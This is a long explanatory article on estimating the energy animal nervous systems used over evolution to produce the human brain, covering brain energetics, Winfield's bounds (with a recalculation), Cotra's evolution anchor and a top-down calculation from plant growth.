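# Estimates of the energy evolution spent producing the human brain

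## What is being estimated, and why

Estimates of the energy evolution spent producing the human brain try to total the energy that animals' nerve cells have used since nervous systems appeared some 600 million years ago. A rough calculation gives about 10^28 joules, with wide uncertainty in both directions. The word "spent" is loose, because evolution itself doesn't use energy. Animals used the energy to live, and the human brain is one of the results of natural selection among them.

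The estimate uses biological data, but much of the interest in it comes from people concerned with artificial intelligence. Some want to know how much computation a machine might need to match human abilities, and they look to evolution because it is the only process known to have produced a human mind without having one to copy. Others want to compare the estimate with the electricity that AI companies use.

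### Energy, computation and their units

A joule is about the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. A 20-watt lamp that burns for a year, or about 31.6 million seconds, uses roughly 630 million joules, or 175 kilowatt-hours. Estimates of evolution's energy use involve both units. The rate at which today's nervous systems use energy is measured in watts, while the total used by all nervous systems throughout history is measured in joules. To calculate the total from the rate, an estimator has to decide how many years to multiply by and whether the rate held steady.

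Computation has a matching pair of units. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Open Philanthropy, 2020) gives these definitions and puts the V100, an AI chip of the time, at about 10^14 FLOP/s. The largest AI training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. A single V100 would need 10^12 seconds, or about 32,000 years, to do that much computation.

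Energy is a firmer quantity than FLOP/s because physiologists can measure how much a brain uses, while nobody can measure its FLOP/s in the same way. Carlsmith asked how many operations would be enough for a computer to do what a brain does, which does not assume that neurons do arithmetic. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* warns that rating nervous systems in FLOP/s may mismeasure them.

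An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million. For example, the supercomputer Frontier uses about six orders of magnitude more power than a human brain: 21 million watts, compared with about 20.

### What a brain runs on

The figure of 20 watts is rounded, and it can be calculated in more than one way. The simplest is to start from the food energy a brain needs, which is about 400 kilocalories a day according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. At 4,184 joules per kilocalorie, that is 1.67 million joules over 86,400 seconds, or about 19 watts.

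Physiologists can also estimate the brain's power use from oxygen, which the body consumes in proportion to the fuel it burns. *Average rate of oxygen consumption of the brain*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological measurements, gives 3.5 millilitres a minute for every 100 grams of brain, or 49 millilitres a minute for a brain of 1,400 grams. Each millilitre corresponds to about 20 joules, which gives 980 joules a minute, or 16 watts (the database does not make this last conversion). *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives a still lower value, about 12 watts. These estimates differ by less than a factor of two, too little to matter much in an estimate whose other inputs may be wrong by a factor of ten.

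A resting adult consumes about 250 millilitres of oxygen a minute, according to Faria-Pereira and Morais (2022) in *Synapses*. The adult human brain takes about a fifth of the body's energy while making up some 2% of its weight. In infants the share is closer to half, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?*, and *From fossils to mind* gives a childhood peak of more than 60% of the body's resting metabolism, at the age when connections between neurons form fastest. The share is only 8% in mice and 13% in monkeys, according to *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism*, although the brain is 2 to 3% of body mass in mice, monkeys and humans. Applying the adult human share to the whole animal kingdom would probably overstate the energy used by its nervous systems by a good deal.

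Concentrating on a task raises the brain's total energy use by only about 5% over rest, according to a review of brain-imaging studies by Monash University neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, as Quanta Magazine reported. Individual regions vary more. Stimulating the visual cortex raised its energy production by 12 to 17% in measurements that Faria-Pereira and Morais cite, and deep sleep can cut a region's glucose use to half its waking level. A steady average is still close enough for these estimates, and it lets an estimator multiply power by time without accounting for what each animal was doing.

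Most of the energy goes on electrical signalling and on staying ready for it. A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, combines them and, if they add up to enough, sends a signal on. Branches called dendrites receive the signals. A long fibre called the axon carries the outgoing signal to junctions called synapses, where it usually releases chemicals that act on the next cell. The signal is a brief flow of ions, or charged atoms, through the cell's membrane. They flow because the neuron keeps more potassium inside than outside and more sodium outside than inside. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this imbalance underlies a standing voltage of about −60 millivolts. Each signal reduces the imbalance a little, and molecular pumps push the ions back. The pumps run on ATP,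 the molecule that supplies energy for most of a cell's work. They run even when the neuron is silent, because ions also leak across its membrane then.

One impulse along an axon costs about 1.2 × 10^8 molecules of ATP, according to *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*. At four impulses a second that comes to nearly 5 × 10^8 molecules per neuron per second, about a fifth of what rodent grey matter uses for each neuron. (Grey matter is the tissue that holds the neurons' cell bodies and synapses.) Faria-Pereira and Morais give a fuller budget:

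| Use of energy in grey matter | Share |
|---|---|
| Synapses | 43% |
| Impulses along axons | 17% |
| Resting voltage of neurons and supporting cells | 15% |
| Housekeeping, such as making proteins and moving cell parts | 25% |

An earlier budget had put the impulses at 47%. That figure was extrapolated from the giant axons of squid, which turned out to be less efficient than vertebrate axons.

By these estimates, grey matter uses about 60% of its energy to send and receive signals, and the rest to keep its cells alive and ready to signal. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, uses about a third as much energy as grey matter and spends very little of it on signals. The total energy that nervous systems consumed is therefore only a loose guide to how much they computed.

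The energy brains need has also affected how they work. Neurons average about four impulses a second, though a rate of about 250 would carry the most information. Zahid Padamsey, a neuroscientist at Weill Cornell Medicine-Qatar, told Quanta Magazine that this is because brains evolved to get the most information per unit of energy, which favours rates below ten a second.

### Natural selection as a search

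Natural selection requires variation and inheritance. The members of a species differ, partly because mutation and sexual reproduction keep producing new combinations of genes. Some variants leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit whatever genes made the difference. Over millions of generations, this amounts to an undirected search through possible organisms.

Programmers use the same principle in evolutionary algorithms, which generate variants of a program and keep the ones that score best. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that testing the variants typically takes the most computation. In nature, the test is an animal's life, and its nervous system runs throughout. This is the reason for counting the energy nervous systems used as part of the energy spent on the search, rather than as incidental to it.

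Evolution did not select specifically for intelligence. Selection also acted on immune systems and cell chemistry, and a cleverer animal that needed more food or took longer to mature could easily lose out to a duller one. The energy total covers everything nervous systems did for the animals that had them, most of which had nothing to do with producing humans.

The search passes on a genome, the DNA an animal inherits, but nothing the animal learned. A mouse that learns where the cat sleeps does not pass that knowledge to its pups in its genes. Humans do pass on knowledge by teaching and writing, but not through the genome. The genome is also small for what it has to build. A human genome has about three billion letters, while the brain has about 86 billion neurons. In the regions that handle learning and memory, each neuron receives inputs from about 10,000 others. Even if only a tenth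 of all neurons had that many inputs, the brain would have more than 80 trillion connections.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argued that the genome must therefore carry the wiring plan in compressed form, a constraint he called the genomic bottleneck. He attributed most animal behaviour to the genome rather than to clever learning, and argued that the wiring animals have at birth lets them learn the rest so fast. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) develops this into a model of two nested loops, in which evolution adjusts the genome and learning adjusts each brain the genome builds.

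Comparisons between AI models and brains rely on two terms, pretraining and lifetime learning. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which the model starts from random settings and learns to predict text. *Of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and the human brain* (Agoston, 2024) describes a version in which the model guesses hidden words across billions of words of text, and training adjusts the strengths of its internal connections until the guesses are right. Lifetime learning is what one brain learns between its formation and adulthood. It starts from wiring that the genome has already shaped, so a child may inherit some of what a language model has to learn from data.

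### What people use the estimate for

People have long argued from evolution that human-level AI is feasible. The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument in two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and if evolution can do that, then people probably can too, before long. Shulman and Bostrom asked how much computing it would take to rerun evolution. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a similar estimate into a forecast of when AI would become "transformative", meaning that it would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

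Cotra estimated a range for the computation needed to train such a system, using several biological reference points, or anchors. One of them, the evolution anchor, is all the computation that animal nervous systems performed from the first neurons to modern humans, about 10^41 FLOP. She gave it a weight of 10%, according to a summary by the research group Epoch AI.

Commentators on the forecast have tended to treat this anchor as an upper bound. Sempere (2022) calls it one in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, puts "as many computations as all animals in history combined" at the far end of what AI might require, and values the method more for limiting the plausible dates than for picking one. The reasoning is that a blind search, with most of its effort going elsewhere,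 eventually produced human intelligence, so engineers who know what they want should not need more computation. But they might need vastly less, and Cotra reserved another 10% of her probability for the case in which all her anchors were much too low.

The second use concerns energy directly. Some people argue that humans also took a lot of energy to train. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this argument in February 2026 when an interviewer asked him about AI's electricity use (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). He counted the food a person eats while growing up, then added human evolution. Whether evolution should be included matters a great deal to this argument, but hardly at all to a forecaster who only wants an upper bound.

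One question is how large the energy total is and how well it is known. A separate question is what the total can validly be compared with. Measuring the power use of every nervous system on Earth to the nearest watt would not settle whether the total can be compared with the electricity used to train an AI model.

The first step is to choose whose energy to count, since the direct ancestors of humans are a tiny fraction of the animals that have ever lived. The power used by nervous systems today can then be estimated in two ways, starting either from the energy that plants capture or from counts of animals and their neurons. Extending that power back over 600 million years gives a total in joules, which can be converted into FLOP and checked against the evolution anchor. With that total, we can ask whether repeating evolution would take as much energy, how the total compares with the energy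 of a training run, and whether evolution should be in that comparison at all.

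## Choosing whose energy counts

Anyone estimating the energy that evolution spent on the human brain has to decide which organisms to count, which part of their energy to count, and over what period. These decisions, called the accounting boundary, usually affect the total more than any measurement does. Published figures for the brain's power use differ by less than a factor of two, while changing the boundary can change the total by a factor of a million or more.

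### Five boundaries

The widest boundary takes in all the sunlight Earth has absorbed since life began, counting the whole climate, including warm oceans and rain, as part of what it took to produce humans. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, put the sunlight reaching Earth at 1.7 × 10^17 watts. The planet reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the remaining 1.2 × 10^17 watts. Life began at least 3.8 billion years ago, according to Crockford in *How much life has ever existed on Earth?*, so the total absorbed since then is about 1.4 × 10^34 joules, or a little less because the young Sun was dimmer. It is hard to accept this total as energy evolution spent, since nearly all of that sunlight only warmed rock, air and water, and would have done the same on a lifeless planet.

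A narrower boundary covers all the energy that plants, algae and some bacteria have stored chemically through photosynthesis. Choosing this boundary means assuming that the whole living world was necessary for humans, or at least that nobody can separate the necessary part from the rest. Lloyd and Reilly draw their boundary around all life, which suits their question because they define "natural intelligence" as the chemistry of every living cell, including DNA repair, and describe billions of years of evolution as its training. By their count, the brain carries out at most a few percent of the elementary chemical steps in a human body. Someone who wants to explain only the brain has less reason to include every bacterium.

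The third option includes all nervous systems since the first neurons but leaves out plants, microbes and the rest of each animal's body. This gives roughly 10^28 joules. It assumes that what mattered was the testing of nervous systems in living animals, and that every lineage with neurons took part. Ajeya Cotra used this boundary for her evolution anchor, although people often describe the anchor more loosely. The forum post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, for example, calls it the total computation "done by evolution", which taken literally would include the chemistry of every cell.

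Some people count only humans, as Sam Altman did when he spoke of the "100 billion people that have ever lived" (Fortune, 2026). Converting that count into energy requires knowing how long people lived. In *The scope of human experience*, Fabiano and Clare (2023) multiplied births in each period by life expectancy and got 3.7 trillion years of human life, including the years that people now alive can still expect to live. At 20 watts per brain, that is 2.3 × 10^21 joules.

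The inputs to this figure are slightly uncertain. *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* by the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a demographic research group, gives about 117 billion births, while a simpler method in Scientific American's article of the same name gives 93 billion. PRB also assumes that people lived only about ten years on average for most of human history. Fabiano and Clare think this is implausibly low, because the hunter-gatherers anthropologists have studied live more than 30 years on average. Using PRB's assumption would cut their total to 2.5 trillion years, still the same order of magnitude.

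A bigger problem with counting all humans is that most of them lived too late. By Fabiano and Clare's figures, more than nine-tenths of all human life-years came after 8000 BCE, long after the human brain reached its modern size. The energy people used in that time went into farming, cities and science, and hardly any went into the brain's evolution. Counting all humans therefore suits an argument about accumulated human knowledge, which was part of Altman's point, better than one about evolution.

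The last of the five is the ancestral line, which counts only the energy used by the populations from which humans descend. It leaves out side branches and all other organisms, including those that those ancestors ate, fled from or competed with.

| Boundary | Life it treats as necessary | Rough total (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight absorbed by Earth | All life and the climate that supports it | 10^34 |
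| All photosynthesis | All life | 6 × 10^30 |
| All nervous systems | Every animal with neurons | 10^28 |
| All humans who have lived | Humans only | 2 × 10^21 (brains) |
| Ancestral line | Direct ancestors only | 8 × 10^20 (whole bodies) |

The totals for photosynthesis and the ancestral line come from Alan Winfield's work, with a correction to the ancestral-line total. These totals should not be added together. Animals live on energy that photosynthesis captured, so the photosynthesis total already includes nearly all the energy that nervous systems have used.

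*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, counts energy even more narrowly. It treats evolution as the slowest of several ways humans learn and gives it a span of years to decades. The review multiplies such spans by 100 watts, the power of a whole human body. For 25 years, about one generation, that comes to 8 × 10^10 joules. This is a reasonable estimate for raising one person, but it leaves out nearly all the selection that produced the person's genome.

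### Winfield's upper bound

The fullest published estimate in energy terms is in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, a short 2014 discussion paper by the Bristol roboticist Alan Winfield. Winfield wanted to challenge the idea that artificial evolution would soon produce human-level AI. For scale, he first asked how much energy natural evolution had used. In Robohub's *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI?* (2014), he put the energy needed to evolve human-level AI artificially at 100,000 exajoules (EJ). An exajoule is 10^18 joules, and by his figures humanity used 539 EJ of primary energy in 2010.

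Winfield's upper bound is the energy that photosynthesis has captured since it began. He applied an estimate of 3,000 EJ a year for the modern world to the last 390 million years, since the middle of the Devonian, the period when plants spread widely over land. That gives 1.17 × 10^12 EJ. For the roughly 3 billion years before then, he assumed that only the sea was productive. Sea and land contribute about equally today, so he used 1,500 EJ a year for the sea, which gives 4.5 × 10^12 EJ. The total is about 5.7 × 10^12 EJ, or 5.7 × 10^30 joules. He called this an upper bound because some of the captured energy ended up in hydrocarbon deposits without powering any organism.

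Nearly four-fifths of this total comes from the period before land plants, which geologists know least about. Planavsky, Reinhard and colleagues (2021) reviewed the evidence on the early biosphere and concluded that marine productivity was low for most of Earth's history, so a constant 1,500 EJ a year is probably too high for the sea. But they also argue that life on land fixed a significant amount of carbon before plants arrived, and Winfield left that out.

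These corrections change the total much less than the choice of whose energy to count. If the ancient sea had captured only a tenth of what Winfield assumed, his total would fall to 1.6 × 10^12 EJ. Even if it had captured nothing, the 390 million years since land plants appeared would still account for about a fifth of his total. Counting only the energy used by all nervous systems, instead of all photosynthesis, divides the total by several hundred.

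### The ancestral line, recalculated

For his lower bound, Winfield followed the human line back to single cells. He chose seven stages from the 39 "concestors" in Richard Dawkins's book *The Ancestor's Tale*, which are the last ancestors that humans share with successive groups of living things. For each stage he estimated how much energy an individual used per day, how old it was when it reproduced, and how many individuals were alive at once. He took the energy figures from Kleiber's law, an observed relationship between an organism's mass and its metabolic rate. He multiplied the energy an individual used before reproducing by the number of generations and by the population, and the seven stages totaled about 8,000 EJ.

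His inputs do not give that answer. The recalculation here is our own check, not a published correction. For the hominids, the line since its split from chimpanzees, it runs as follows:

- One individual uses 8,500 kilojoules a day for 15 years: 8,500 × 365 × 15 = 46,537,500 kilojoules.
- Six million years contain 400,000 generations of 15 years.
- With 1,000 individuals in each generation, the total is 46,537,500 × 400,000 × 1,000 = 1.86 × 10^16 kilojoules.
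- An exajoule is 10^15 kilojoules, so this is 18.6 EJ.

Winfield's table gives 186.15 EJ. Every other row is also ten times too large, which suggests a single slip in converting kilojoules to exajoules.

| Stage | Length (million years) | Population | Printed total (EJ) | Recalculated (EJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hominids | 6 | 1,000 | 186 | 18.6 |
| Primates | 20 | 1,000 | 292 | 29.2 |
| Mammals | 150 | 10,000 | 5,475 | 547.5 |
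| Land vertebrates | 200 | 10,000 | 730 | 73 |
| Sea vertebrates | 200 | 10,000 | 730 | 73 |
| Multi-celled organisms | 100 | 100,000 | 365 | 36.5 |
| Single-celled organisms | 3,000 | 100,000,000 | 109 | 10.9 |
| Total | 3,676 | | 7,887 | 789 |

Multiplying power by time is a quicker way to confirm the hominid row. A body that uses 8,500 kilojoules a day runs at 98 watts, so 1,000 of them use 98,000 watts. Over 6 million years, or 1.9 × 10^14 seconds, that again comes to 1.86 × 10^19 joules. The age at reproduction doesn't affect the total, because longer generations mean more energy per individual but proportionally fewer generations. Each row therefore depends only on the power of one body, the length of the stage, and the population.

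The corrected lower bound is about 790 EJ, or roughly 18 months of human energy use at the 2010 rate. The printed figure of 8,000 EJ, which Winfield repeated in a later essay, *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, would be nearly 15 years of use. The correction widens the gap between his two bounds from a factor of about 700 million to about 7 billion, but it barely affects his argument, which was about rough scale.

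### How good the population guesses are

The estimated lengths of the stages are reasonably secure. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split between humans and chimpanzees to 5.5–6.3 million years ago, which fits Winfield's 6 million. The population estimates are much less secure, and Winfield admitted he could do "little more than guess". He reasoned that a very small population would have had too little genetic diversity, and that a very large one made no sense if the animals could reach only a limited group of mates.

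Geneticists can test such guesses, because a population's past size leaves traces in its DNA. They estimate the effective population size, roughly the number of breeding animals that would account for the genetic variation they see. The real number is usually larger. For northern elephant seals, *Genomic and fitness consequences of a near-extinction event* gives an effective size of about 12,900 before commercial sealing, close to the 10,000 that Winfield assumed for mammals. But Chan, Anderson and Hadly (2006), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Timing and Severity of a Population Bottleneck*, found that a burrowing rodent in Patagonia had an effective population of about 95,000 females before it collapsed to fewer than 300. Early mammals were mostly small, so the rodent may be the better guide. A tenfold larger mammal population would return that row to the 5,475 EJ that Winfield printed by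 mistake.

Winfield's figure of 1,000 hominids looks far too low, at least for recent times. PRB estimates that 2 million people were alive by 50,000 BCE. Its early figures are very rough, since it starts from two people in 190,000 BCE and assumes steady growth within each period. Still, Fabiano and Clare calculate from the same data that people lived a combined 279 billion years between 190,000 and 50,000 BCE. At 98 watts per body, that is about 870 EJ, more than the corrected total for Winfield's entire line back to the first cells.

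The disagreement is partly about what the ancestral line includes. Winfield meant something like a breeding group, while demographers count a whole species. The whole species seems the better choice over long periods, because neighbouring groups exchange mates and an individual's descendants eventually spread well beyond its group. Counting the whole species would raise the figures in every row, perhaps by a factor of a hundred or more.

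Winfield's row for single-celled organisms also contains two errors. He gave each cell 0.0001 kilojoules a day, or about 0.004 joules an hour, which is the rate he uses elsewhere in the paper for an organism weighing a milligram. Most cells weigh less than a millionth of that, so the rate is too high. His population of 100 million is too low, since about that many microbes live in half a cup of seawater. Neither error affects an estimate of nervous-system energy, because single cells have no neurons.

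The table also counts the energy used by whole bodies. Applying the brain's share of the body's energy (20% for humans, 13% for monkeys and 8% for mice) to the hominid, primate and mammal rows leaves about 51 EJ. The earlier vertebrates and multi-celled animals would add perhaps another 15 EJ if their nervous systems also used 8%, though the actual figure is probably lower. Brains and nerves along the ancestral line would then have used about 60 EJ, or 6 × 10^19 joules.

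For the ancestral line, uncertainty about an input can matter as much as the choice of boundary. A plausible change in the hominid population could double the total. But counting all nervous systems instead raises the total far more. Winfield's population estimates would have to be more than ten million times too low for the whole-body total to reach 10^28 joules.

### How much other life was necessary

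Winfield's lower bound explicitly assumes that once a lineage has branched away from the human line, its later evolution had no part in producing humans. This is a strong assumption. He thought it uncontroversial for lungfish and for starfish and their relatives, but more doubtful for insects and plants. Human ancestors ate both, many of the plants needed insects to pollinate them, and fruit-eating primates could not have evolved without fruit trees.

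The case for a wide boundary goes beyond food. Natural selection favours traits that work in a particular environment, and most of an animal's environment consists of other living things. Prey that notice predators early are more likely to survive, which in turn favours cleverer predators. Parasites also affect which animals survive. Organisms change the conditions that they and their neighbours live in, a process biologists call niche construction. If human ancestors owed their brains partly to such pressures, there is a case for counting the energy used by the animals that exerted them, and by the animals and plants that supported those animals, but it is then hard to find a principled limit on what to include.

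But this reasoning doesn't justify counting every species, because a species can share the living world with human ancestors without having been necessary to them. The Patagonian rodent lives on a continent that humans reached only after their brains had evolved. Countless species of deep-sea fish and island insects also live in places that humans had not reached by then. Some of these species may have affected human ancestors indirectly, through the atmosphere or through animals that migrated, but nobody has traced such an effect to the human brain.

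Some organisms supported the search for a brain without being part of it. Plants kept animals alive but did not test any variants of a nervous system, whereas a fish or an insect did test one, even if its lineage led nowhere near humans. Whether to count the energy used in such tests depends on the question. Most of these side branches are irrelevant to an estimate of the energy that actually led to the human brain. They do matter to an estimate of the energy needed to find such a brain by blind search, because a search that can't identify the successful lineage in advance might have to try a great many.

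This is the best argument for counting all nervous systems, and it suits Cotra's purpose because she wanted a generous estimate of how much computation a search might need. She did not have to show that every animal contributed. The argument is weaker as a justification for the exact total, because selection often favoured less intelligent animals, which makes it a stretch to describe every side branch as a failed attempt at human intelligence.

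Winfield concluded that the share of Earth's life that was necessary for human evolution is "something we cannot know", because species and their environments have shaped one another in too many ways to disentangle. He seems to be right about the exact share. Biologists can rule out a direct contribution from some isolated lineages, and they know that direct ancestors were necessary, but organisms in neither group used almost all of the energy in dispute.

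Later work has not narrowed the gap. Winfield's later essay repeats his two bounds. Crockford and his colleagues set out to estimate how much life has ever existed, which could improve the upper bound but doesn't show which of that life mattered to human evolution. Lloyd and Reilly count all life and Olin-Ammentorp counts a single generation, but none of them tries to measure how much of evolution was necessary. Counting all nervous systems is therefore a convention. It is practical because biologists can estimate the energy those nervous systems used, either from the energy available to animals or from the number of animals and their neurons.

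## Working down from plant growth to nervous systems

One way to estimate the power used by all nervous systems today is to start with how much plant matter grows on Earth each year. Ecologists know this amount fairly well, and animals can't burn more food than that. Multiplying the energy in this growth by the fraction that animals burn, and then by the fraction of an animal's energy that its nervous system uses, gives the estimate. Power is given here in terawatts (TW), where 1 TW is 10^12 watts.

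### The food supply

Biologists usually measure photosynthesis by the mass of carbon it turns into sugars and other compounds. *Gross* primary production is all of that carbon, about 250 billion tonnes (gigatonnes) a year according to *The geologic history of primary productivity*. Plants and algae burn more than half of it for their own energy, and the rest, *net* primary production, feeds other organisms.

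*The metabolic rate of the biosphere and its components* (Hoehler, Mankel and colleagues, 2023) gives these flows in watts. Photosynthesis captures about 2,800 TW of light and converts 280 TW of it to chemical energy. The organisms that captured it use 170 TW, which leaves 110 TW for animals, fungi and all the microbes that don't photosynthesise. Only this 110 TW is relevant here, so an estimate that started from the captured light would be about 25 times too high at the first step.

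The last figure is easy to check. For the ocean, Hoehler and colleagues use a net production of 52 gigatonnes of carbon a year. For land, they take the carbon that soil organisms respire, 39 gigatonnes, from Ciais, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical estimates of regional carbon budgets imply reduced global soil heterotrophic respiration*. That is about 80% of net production on land, which must then be about 49 gigatonnes. Land and sea together come to roughly 100 gigatonnes, or 10^17 grams. Each gram of carbon in food releases about 37 kilojoules at sea and 40 on land. With 39 as a round value, our own arithmetic runs:

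- 10^17 grams × 39,000 joules = 3.9 × 10^21 joules a year.
- Dividing by the 3.16 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives 1.24 × 10^14 watts, or 124 TW.

This is a little more than 110 TW, partly because fires and the timber trade remove some plant matter before anything can eat it. Winfield's figure for photosynthesis, 3,000 exajoules a year, is equal to 95 TW, so the three figures agree to within about a third. The ocean part is less certain than the land part. BioNumbers' *Oceanic primary production (P)* gives a range of 35 to 65 gigatonnes, based on several estimates, including the 1998 global study by Christopher Field and colleagues. Moving from one end of that range to the other would change the world total by less than a third. The next two steps are much less certain than this one.

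### What animals burn

An animal doesn't use all the energy in what it eats. *Zooplankton and the Ocean Carbon Cycle* (Steinberg and Landry, 2017) reports that of every 100 units of carbon small drifting sea animals eat, typically about 30 pass out as waste, 50 go to respiration, and 20 become growth and eggs. Respiration, the burning of food for energy, is the part that can power a nervous system.

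A predator that eats such animals gets at most the 20 units and respires 10 of them. The next predator up the food chain gets four and respires two. Small animals that eat plants, microbes or dead matter therefore burn most of the energy that animals use, and predators such as lions and tuna burn very little of it.

Steinberg and Landry estimate that grazers under 0.2 millimetres long, nearly all of them single cells without neurons, eat about 66% of the ocean's plant growth. These grazers turn about 30% of their food into growth, which leaves up to 11.5 gigatonnes of carbon a year for larger zooplankton to eat. If the carbon passes through a second single-celled grazer before it reaches an animal, only 3.4 gigatonnes are left. Biologists don't know which figure is closer to the ocean average.

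The larger zooplankton, from 0.2 to 20 millimetres, are mostly true animals. Copepods, tiny crustaceans, make up 70–90% of them by number. Hernández-León and Ikeda (2005), in *A global assessment of mesozooplankton respiration in the ocean*, combined published measurements of the amount of this zooplankton at each latitude and its respiration rate per unit weight. They estimated that it respires 13.0 ± 4.2 gigatonnes of carbon a year. At 37 kilojoules per gram of carbon, that is about 15 TW (range 10 to 20), or about 12% of all net production on land and at sea.

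That result was three to eight times higher than earlier estimates, which largely relied on the assumption that each feeding level passes on a tenth of its food. That assumption limited zooplankton to about 5% of the respiration of all plankton. Measured biomass and respiration rates are better evidence, but there are fewer measurements at greater depths. Hernández-León and Ikeda had 838 data points for the top 200 metres and only 12 for waters below 1,000 metres. The sparse deep-sea data matter less because four-fifths of the respiration was in the top 200 metres.

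A more serious problem is that the zooplankton don't seem to eat enough to support this much respiration. Steinberg and Landry point out that an earlier carbon budget had them eating 11.5 gigatonnes of carbon a year and absorbing about 8, while their respiration in the top 200 metres alone was 10.4, and animals can't burn more than they absorb. Steinberg and Landry kept the respiration figure and concluded that zooplankton probably eat two to three times more plant matter than field studies had suggested, unless they get much of their food by eating one another and their own droppings. If the feeding figure is right instead, and half of the food is used for respiration, the zooplankton burn about 6.7 TW. So 15 TW is a reasonable middle value, but half that wouldn't be surprising.

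Fish, squid, whales and other larger sea animals live mostly on zooplankton growth, which Steinberg and Landry put at no more than 4.2 gigatonnes a year, equivalent to 4.9 TW. If larger animals ate all of it and respired half, they would use about 2.5 TW. Seabed animals can't add much, because Hoehler and colleagues estimate that everything living in the top ten centimetres of sediment, including microbes, uses only 3 TW.

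The evidence is much worse on land. Soil organisms use 50 TW, but bacteria and fungi account for most of it, and nobody has a good figure for the animals' share. According to *A soil food web approach to integrate soil fauna into multitrophic biogeochemistry*, soil animals outweigh the animals above ground in most regions and turn over carbon quickly for their small mass. But many of them also get plants' energy only after microbes have burned part of it. Springtails feed on fungi and some nematodes feed on bacteria, according to *Global distribution of soil fauna functional groups and their estimated litter consumption*.

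Nematodes, or roundworms, make up about four-fifths of all land animals by number. Van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues, in *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale*, counted them in 6,759 soil samples and extrapolated to a global total of 4.4 × 10^20 worms, weighing about 0.3 gigatonnes. If a tenth of that weight is carbon, and each gram of carbon uses 0.012 watts, the average resting rate across the 2,900 species in Hoehler and colleagues' database, the world's soil nematodes use about 0.4 TW. Two-thirds of the rates in the database lie within a factor of five of the average, so anything from 0.07 to 1.8 TW would be plausible. Earthworms, mites, termites and other land animals would add to this total.

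Hoehler and colleagues estimated that people use 1.07 TW and livestock 3.9 TW. Together, people and livestock use about 4% of the world's net production. Hoehler and colleagues could not determine the power used by wild animals that live outside the soil, but they thought it was probably small.

### The nervous system's share

The standard source for the last step is more than forty years old. Mink, Blumenschine and Adams (1981), in *Ratio of central nervous system to body metabolism in vertebrates*, compared 42 species and found that most adult vertebrates spend 2–8% of their resting energy on the brain and spinal cord. Some of their results:

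| Animals | Share of resting energy |
|---|---|
| Most vertebrates | 2.7–7.7% |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates (mean of 8 species) | 4.8% |
| Warm-blooded vertebrates (mean of 34 species) | 5.5% |
| Primates | over 10% |
| Mouse | 8.5% |
| Horse, cow, pig and chicken | 1.6–2.0% |
| Elephant | 2.0% |
| Ostrich | 0.7% |
| Finback whale | 0.5% |

The low values for farm animals may result from breeding for meat and size, since domestic pigs have brains 30% lighter for their body weight than their wild relatives do. Very large animals also have low values, and Mink and colleagues suggested that the usual relationship does not hold at that size.

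Hardly any of these shares are direct measurements. Mink and colleagues found oxygen measurements for whole living brains in only five species: rat, cat, dog, rhesus monkey and human. They fitted a curve to these measurements, in which larger brains use less energy per gram, and applied it to the brain weights of other warm-blooded animals. They had energy-use data for spinal cord tissue from only three species: a frog, the guinea pig and the calf.

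They had no measurements from the living brains of cold-blooded animals, so they took the mammal curve and corrected it for temperature. Nervous tissue works about 2.1 times faster for every 10 °C of warming, so cooling it from 37 °C to 20 °C divides its energy use by about 3.5. By their formula, a one-gram fish brain at 20 °C uses 0.021 millilitres of oxygen a minute, or about 0.007 watts at 20 joules per millilitre. The 4.8% average for cold-blooded vertebrates therefore assumes that a gram of fish brain uses as much energy as a gram of rat or cat brain would at the same temperature.

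The shares also apply to resting animals, but wild animals spend much of their time swimming, flying or looking for food. A very active person can burn twice as much energy as an inactive one, but the brain's use rises much less, so its share falls. The effect in other species is less clear. Mink and colleagues cite evidence that the body and brain tissue both use energy about twice as fast in active kinds of fish as in sluggish ones, which would leave the share unchanged. The shares also leave out nerves beyond the brain and spinal cord, which makes them slightly too low.

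A larger difficulty is that none of the 42 species is an invertebrate, and invertebrates do most of the animal kingdom's respiration. Mink and colleagues proposed that an animal has a best ratio between the energy it spends on control and the energy it spends on the muscles it controls, with control using 5–10% as much. If this is true, it should also hold for invertebrates such as copepods. But they proposed this hypothesis to explain the vertebrate data, so those data can't also be the evidence for applying it to invertebrates. A jellyfish, which has a loose net of nerves and no brain, might well be far below 5%.

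### Multiplying the steps

A simple version of the calculation uses 5% for both shares, which gives 124 TW × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.31 TW, or about 3 × 10^11 watts. This estimate is probably too low.

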